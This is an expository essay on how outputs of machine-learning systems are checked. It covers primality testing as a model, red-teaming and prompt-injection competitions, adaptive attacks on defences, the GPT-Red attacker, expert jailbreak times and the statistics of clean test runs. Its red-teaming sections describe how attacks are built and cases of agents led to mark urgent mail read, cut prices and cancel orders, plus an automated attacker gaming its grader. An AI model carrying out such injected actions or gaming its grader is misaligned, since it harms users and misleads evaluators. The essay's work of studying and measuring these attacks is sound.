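# Checking the outputs of machine-learning systems: red teaming, self-critique, consistency probing and code testing, and why errors remain

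## What would it take for checking to drive errors to zero?

Machine-learning systems make mistakes, and the people who deploy them try to catch the mistakes before they do harm. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text, and which now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Nobody wrote their behaviour line by line, so people can't learn it by reading the source code and instead judge the systems by checking what they do. A check is any procedure meant to determine whether an output, or a whole system, is acceptable.

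A shop that uses a language model to answer questions about refunds can check it in four common ways. In red teaming, staff or hired outsiders pose as difficult customers and try to get the model to approve a refund that the shop's policy forbids. In self-critique, the shop prompts the model to find faults in its own draft reply. In consistency probing, the shop asks the same question several times, or in several wordings, and compares the replies. If two replies give the return period as 30 days and a third gives it as 14, at least one is wrong. If the model also writes code, such as a function that calculates the refund on a half-used voucher, the shop can use code testing, which runs the function on orders for which the right amount is already known.

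All four methods find real mistakes, and a computer can easily repeat most of them. This suggests that we could keep checking until the errors are gone. In at least one area of computing, this provably works.

### Verifiers and their two kinds of error

A specification states what counts as a correct or acceptable output. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. The shop's specification is its refund policy, which is harder to write down than it looks because it must settle cases such as whether a coat worn once indoors counts as "unused".

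A verifier is a check that accepts or rejects one output at a time. It can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "oracle" for a verifier that never falsely accepts and "imperfect" for the kind most people have, such as a language model acting as judge or a set of unit tests (small programs that each try a piece of code on one case). They treat false rejections as less serious because the system can produce another answer and submit that, whereas after a false acceptance nobody has a reason to try again.

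Trying again takes more inference-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a query after training, whether for longer reasoning, more attempts or more checking.

Judging one output also differs from judging the system that produced it. A model that has decided 999 out of 1,000 refunds correctly may be getting the present one wrong, and a shop that proves today's decision right learns little about tomorrow's. Red teaming mostly tests systems, while unit tests check individual pieces of code.

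### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

The 999 in 1,000 is an average over the questions customers asked. Developers usually train a machine-learning system on one set of data and test it on another, and Kohli and colleagues point out that this measures average performance, not worst-case performance. In their example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. Someone then adds carefully calculated noise that changes no pixel by more than 0.0078, which is too little for a person to see. The classifier now labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

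The altered photograph is an adversarial input, which is an input someone has chosen to make a system or its check fail. Two kinds used against language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the customer list.

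The gap between average and worst-case performance can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose one phrase in a million makes the refund model pay out to anybody. That flaw adds one in a million to the error rate across ordinary customers, but the rate is 100% for a customer who has found the phrase on a forum.

The worst case can also occur without an adversary. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that found their way through three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average, yet failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. A deliberate search for failures found these mazes, which random sampling almost never turned up.

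### A check whose error does fall to zero

Cryptography needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, which are too large to check by trying every possible divisor. The usual alternative is the Miller–Rabin test. In 1976, Gary Miller found the condition it relies on, and Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, used that condition to build a fast randomized test.

One round tests an odd number n. We write n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd, and pick a base a at random from 1 to n − 1. We then compute the remainder of a^d on division by n and square it repeatedly, taking the remainder each time, until we reach a^(n−1). If n is prime, a^(n−1) always leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose square leaves remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. So for a prime, the chain of remainders must end at 1, and must either start at 1 or reach n − 1 before the end. If it doesn't, n is composite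 (a product of smaller numbers), and the base is called a "witness" to this.

The test can catch or miss the composite number 91, which is 7 × 13, depending on the base. Since n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, the test only needs to raise the base to the 45th power and take the remainder after dividing by 91. With base 3 the remainder is 27, and because this is neither 1 nor 90, 91 is correctly identified as composite. With base 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes as a prime. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 wrongly pass 91, so a single round with a random base has a one in five chance of accepting it.

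Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. A composite therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and k rounds with fresh random bases with probability at most 4^-k. This bound is about 10^-12 for twenty rounds. For thirty it is below 10^-18, which Rabin thought small compared with the error rate of computers at the time. A prime passes every round, so the test never rejects one.

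He also warned against reading the bound as the chance that a number that passed is composite. Among numbers of 250 binary digits, roughly one in 173 is prime. If every composite passed as often as the theorem allows, one round would pass the one prime and about 43 of the 172 composites, so a number that passed would still very probably be composite. After twenty rounds, the expected number of composites that pass falls to about 172 × 10^-12, which is negligible. Likewise, for any verifier, including one that reads a language model's answers, how far to trust an acceptance depends on what share of the outputs it was given were wrong.

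### The three conditions

The result rests on three conditions:

1. The error of each round is bounded on every input.
2. Each repeat fails independently of the last.
3. The property tested is exactly the one wanted.

Rabin's test meets the first condition because his theorem, as he stated explicitly, involves no averaging over numbers, so there is no number on which the test does badly. It meets the second by using fresh random bases, and the third because any number above 1 that has no witnesses is prime.

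Real software has broken the first two conditions. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries handle numbers chosen by an opponent. OpenSSL advertised an error probability below 2^-80, but that figure was an average over randomly drawn numbers. Large random composites hardly ever fool the test, so OpenSSL used fewer rounds for larger numbers. The researchers constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL declared prime with probability 1/16, the worst-case bound for two rounds. Guaranteeing an error probability of at most 2^-80 on any input takes forty rounds.

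The rounds were not independent in the GNU GMP library, which started its random-number generator from the same state every time. The bases therefore depended only on the number under test, and anyone could work them out in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a composite that passed 15 rounds, the recommended minimum, on every run. Several other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and for these the researchers built composites for which no base on the list is a witness, so adding rounds doesn't help. The rounds have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and here they all fail together. Some of the libraries later changed their tests. Two of the researchers, Massimo and Paterson, designed a replacement, which they present in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* as a test with a guarantee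 for all inputs.

An older method, the Fermat test, shows why the third condition matters. It checks only that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. This holds for every prime n and every base a that n does not divide. It also holds for certain composites, the Carmichael numbers, with every base that shares no factor with them. One of Rabin's examples is 652,969,351, or 271 × 811 × 2,971. More than 99% of bases share no factor with it, so twenty rounds of the Fermat test wrongly pass it as prime about nine times in ten. Twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin do so about once in a trillion. The Fermat test uses nearly the same arithmetic and the same supply of random bases, but it checks a property that some composites share with the primes.

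None of the four common checks on a language model comes with a theorem like Rabin's. When a red team fails to break a system, this shows only that the attacks it tried failed. A model that reviews its own answer twice relies on the same training both times, so it is doubtful that the reviews are independent. The same doubt applies to several answers from one model. A unit test shows that code gives the right result on one case, but the code needs to be right on all of them. How much each of these limits matters is an empirical question, and the answer varies considerably between checks.

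Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formally written mathematical argument, come closer, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives separate assurances for the statement and the proof. Researchers have also built methods for language models around conditions like Rabin's, hoping that the error will fall steadily with more effort.

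### Refusing to answer, and wrong answer keys

A model can easily avoid wrong answers by declining every question, and a verifier can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything. Declining to answer, called abstention, is often sensible in moderation, but it makes an error rate hard to interpret without the share of questions answered.

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 and gets 3 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Model B answers 95 and gets 9 wrong, an error rate of about 9.5%. A's error rate is about half of B's, but B gives 86 correct answers and A gives only 57. Which model is better depends on how bad a mistake is compared with how useful a right answer is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 57 − 3c and B scores 86 − 9c, so A scores higher when c is above about 4.8.

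Stroebl and colleagues applied this kind of accounting to generated code. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost up to 8, and submitting nothing scored 0. With some weaker models, once the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was zero. This is because, if the penalty for a mistake is c points, an answer that is right with probability p is worth giving only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for a penalty of 4 and 89% for a penalty of 8. The experiment used models from 2024 and earlier. The same thresholds apply to today's models, which would exceed them far more often.

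All of these figures depend on somebody being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the answer key may be faulty. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, on which a program compares a model's answer with a stored one. By January 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had found two faulty items in the hardest tier, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had an error in the problem statement, and the other had an error in the grader that required Epoch AI to re-grade models' earlier answers.

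In May a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Every score published before the revision measured agreement with an answer key that was partly wrong. To get full marks on the old version, a model would probably have had to reproduce some of the key's mistakes.

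## How is red teaming done, and what does it find?

A red team looks for failures that ordinary questions would almost never reveal, such as the one phrase in a million that makes a model handling refunds pay anyone who uses it.

### The steps of an exercise

A red team first sets a goal and a threat model. The goal is to cause a particular failure, such as getting a shop's chatbot to grant a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The threat model describes what the attacker knows and can change. The shop's customers can type anything into the chat window but can't edit the shop's instructions to the model, so an attack that depends on editing them doesn't show what customers could do. The team then writes inputs, runs the system on them and grades the results. The developers fix what they can, usually by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the team attacks the repaired system.

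The choices made at each step affect the result, as a large public competition shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people attacked 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. The models worked as agents, using tools such as an email account or a code repository on a user's behalf. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task, a place where outside text reaches the agent, and a harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read. A successful attack also had to leave no clue in the agent's final reply, because most users read only that.

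The attackers had some advantages under this threat model. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several turns. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

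Every model in the competition failed at least once. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates per goal were much higher. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per goal is more useful to a shop that wants to know whether a determined person can get a forbidden refund, because that person will try more than once.

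For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses, the growth should have slowed as participants found them. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new, and some of the steady growth probably comes from people reusing attacks that had already worked.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against a weaker model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a team that tested Claude with only those attacks would have found no failures.

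### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Collecting old attacks is nevertheless common, because it takes fewer resources than the alternatives and gives every system the same test. People can instead write new attacks, which takes time and skill, or a program can search for them. In such a search, one language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, another scores how close each came to the goal, and the program keeps the best and repeats. Developers can also train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score.

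An adaptive attacker can use any of these three methods, studying the defence and adjusting the attack to it, which isn't possible with a fixed list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using a method suited to each. For most of these defences, attack success had originally been reported as near zero. Attack success, now counted as the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually got through, rose above 90% for most of them.

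The 12 defences work in different ways. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. MetaSecAlign is a model trained on examples of attacks. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed test, but the adaptive search raised this to 96%. PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate, smaller models that try to recognise and block attacks.

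MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text and not from the user. The search succeeded against one model protected by MELON in 76% of cases without information on how the defence worked, and in 95% once the researchers gave it the published details.

The table gives some results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The search could query the system up to 800 times per case. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the defence on.

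| Defence | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% | 39% |
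| MELON | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even without a defence. A developer who added PromptGuard and ran only this test would see a perfect score and might credit PromptGuard, even though the search succeeded just as often with PromptGuard as without it. Other defences did help. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though the researchers expect that a larger search budget would reverse most of this drop. PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro best, but partly because the agent did less. It completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

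Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But the researchers counted all the participants as one attacker, whereas the search had a single run per scenario and would probably have succeeded more often with several, so the result doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

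Most submissions in the competition failed. With the MELON defense in place, no more than 2.4% succeeded against any model, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks against the defense.

### Errors in grading

These rates all depend on a grader that decides whether each attack worked. The grader is a verifier, so a false acceptance means it missed a successful attack, and a false rejection means it counted a failed attack as successful.

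In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack had to pass two graders. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action the attacker wanted, which is fairly clear-cut. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack passed only if every score exceeded 7. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. The threshold strongly affects the measured success rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate of harmful actions was about 16%, roughly twice the 8.5% success rate. An attack can still harm the user, for example by causing a missed contract deadline, even if the agent's reply contains a clue.

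The measured success rate also depends on which attempts are graded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and the rest count as failures even if a participant overlooked a success. The 8,648 recorded successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

An automated attacker can learn to exploit the grader instead of the system under test. One of the attackers trained by Nasr and colleagues got a high score in a way that gave no meaningful evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases, and they warn that models used to grade harmful outputs are themselves vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The automatic check in their human red-teaming competition also sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

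Grading gets harder as systems improve. Suppose 5 of 10,000 attempts break a model, and the grader wrongly reports a break for 1% of harmless responses. It will report about 100 false breaks and at most 5 real ones. Somebody has to read the reported breaks before the measured rate is useful, and even then they won't find the breaks that the grader missed, which are scattered among the thousands of attempts it passed.

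### Why repairing known attacks is not enough

Developers can often block an attack once they know of it. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June with the jailbreak addressed. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic said that its updated filter stops the exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover attacks that nobody has reported yet.

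Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works for a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. A model may have many of these, so blocking one can leave an attacker with plenty of others. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

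Nasr and colleagues tested three defences, including MetaSecAlign, that train a model on a large collection of attacks in the hope that it will learn to resist attacks more generally. Their adaptive attacks got past all three. They point to a similar history in image recognition, where classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered pictures soon failed against newly computed alterations. Real gains came when researchers generated new alterations throughout training, aimed at the classifier as it stood at that moment. Even then, the gains applied only to the kinds of alteration used in training. Researchers can define such a kind exactly for pictures, for instance as all changes of less than a certain amount per pixel, but nobody has a comparable definition that covers every misleading email.

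### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI has applied the same idea to language models on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model of that name, which OpenAI trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round:

1. The training program picks a task for a defender, a point where outside text enters it, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting hold of private data.
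2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. It can do this a limited number of times before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the threat model, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
4. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

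Reinforcement learning then updates both the attacker and the defender. Because the defender must also finish its task, it can't do well by refusing everything. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI GPT-5 production model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

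OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post published with the paper, the automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier result, in which people beat automated search by 100% to 69%, because the two studies measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack that it misses.

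GPT-Red also found faults in a deployed system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

GPT-Red's main purpose, however, was to make OpenAI's own models harder to attack. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In an exercise based on the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and its success rate had fallen with each successive model. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time. When the researchers replayed the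 attacks that people had written for the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one attack as successful, but inspection showed that this was a mistake.

The results were weaker on the hardest tests. OpenAI had reserved the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks for evaluation and trained only on the weaker half. It had also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of this training. On these reserved sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set.

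All of these are a developer's tests of its own model, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Some of the test cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so no model can get a perfect score. The competition exercise left out the protections that OpenAI adds around the model, so its success rate is higher than a real attacker should expect. In other ways the figures may be too favourable, because GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks that unfold over several turns. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved".

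Another weakness of using GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6 is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still revise each attack during the test in response to what GPT-5.6 did, which makes the test much better than a fixed list of attacks. A stricter test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself. OpenAI says in its post that further training of this kind has kept turning up new threats to existing models, which gives some reason to expect that the stricter test would find more.

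### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is easier to interpret than a success rate, which depends on how many hopeless attempts were counted.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to make the first answer forbidden questions about biology, but more than 7 hours and a new method for the second. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

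Progress was also uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past the defences took about 5 hours in this area, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with publicly downloadable weights are particularly hard to protect, because users can train the refusals away or remove the filters. More capable models were generally hardly any safer. In AISI's data, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge account for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resist attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

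Red teams have still got past the safeguards of more recent models within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's then newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, relays OpenAI's own safety documentation on GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to the same documentation, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them.

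The good results from GPT-Red are consistent with this because they concern prompt injection. A model can get much better at ignoring instructions hidden in an email and still be vulnerable to a user who wants help with a cyberattack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, perhaps because they tested it before OpenAI's final repairs, or because skilled people can find attacks that FAR.AI's methods miss.

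Such differences in effort are the best argument for red teaming. Few attackers are experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a comparable attack. If getting a forbidden answer takes a day of skilled work instead of ten minutes with a public method, many people will give up. Even a defence that eventually fails can delay attackers, and AISI suggests using that time to strengthen other protections before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widespread. Without red teaming, developers would have little idea where to direct this work.

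But 7 hours is only how long one team needed with the methods it had, and less work might be enough to break the system. A better idea could suddenly reduce the time needed, and automation may do so too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation of this kind can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

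## How much does a clean test record prove?

A test without failures can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but it can't show that the system never fails. The limit is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use and the trials are independent.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all cases. It passes one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this probability to 5%:

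(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

If a shop tests its refund model on 1,000 typical questions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. With 50 customers a day, that would be about one mistake a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) cites 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them asked one question, a model with the same test record could still make up to 3.6 million errors.

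The upper bound on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. A person or program also has to grade every test, and a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

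### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works is likely to succeed at least once if it is repeated enough times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the same 1% average success rate can arise in different ways. If the model chooses its words partly at random, every attempt may have the same 1% chance, and the 63% figure is right. If instead one trick in a hundred always works and the others never do, someone who picks a trick at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries all hundred is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure, as automated searches do, can also do much better than 63%.

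Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition shows how unevenly failures can be distributed. Participants made about 500 attempts per model and scenario on average. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, and attackers beat the model in 35% of the scenarios. If every attempt had independently had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten it in more than 90%.

### Software that must almost never fail

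Engineers who build aircraft software found the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

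The requirement is this strict because aircraft fly for so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Repairing bugs as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In data from some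 large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a clean record is to continue. If we know nothing about a system's failure rate beforehand and it runs for t hours without a failure, their model gives a probability of t/(t + s) that it will run for another s hours without one. For s = t this is one half. If we count answers instead of hours, a system that has given 1,000 answers without a mistake has an even chance of getting the next 1,000 all correct, and about one chance in a thousand of getting the next million all correct.

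A more confident forecast needs evidence from outside the test, such as signs that the design is simple enough that it might contain no faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that it isn't realistic to expect a machine-learning model to have no faults, because failures are too easy to find.

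Language models can be tested faster than flight software because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and each needs only seconds or minutes for most answers. A large developer could therefore run 3 million trials. Grading the outputs is harder to speed up, and Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

### When a benchmark is too small

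The rule of three gives a bound, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much a clean result should change its opinion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, gives a way to calculate this. The mathematics is elementary and correct, but some of the conclusions depend on debatable assumptions.

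Kaur compares two possibilities: a model gives harmful answers at some rate p, or at half that rate. A halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, according to Kaur. A clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a tester thinks a model's failure rate on such requests is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%, because a model with either rate would probably pass all 520 prompts.

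The evidential ceiling is Kaur's term for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run can halve the odds only if p, the rate at which the harm occurs, is above roughly one in 72,000. For rarer harms, no passive benchmark within the budget is large enough to do this.

The trial budget is an assumption, and a developer that could grade 10 million trials would move the boundary to about one in 7 million. The choice to compare p with half of p matters less, because comparing it with a rate of zero would only halve the number of trials needed. The exact boundary is debatable, but testing for very rare harms takes a very large number of trials.

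Kaur also claims that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results are evidence for the lower of the two rates being compared, because the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers and the lower one between two and three, so the claim doesn't mean that a clean run outweighs a warning sign. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure proves the model can produce the harmful output, whereas a clean run, however long, can hardly show that it can't.

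Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and names five of them. The table applies the formula (1 − p)^n to their sizes.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful | Chance of a clean run if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 96% |
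| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |

Comparing two models is even harder. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance would be 23%.

These figures account only for the size of each test set. The 250 XSTest prompts test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model gives harmful answers. The figures also treat every prompt as an independent trial, although test sets often contain many prompts written from one template. If the prompts come in families of ten and the results within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

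Kaur extends the argument to red teams, counting each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, the odds fall by only a third. A developer can estimate how often the team breaks unsafe models by running it against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

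### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A count of passes doesn't show how close each one came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in a thousand chance of answering it, or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures in deployment from a much smaller test.

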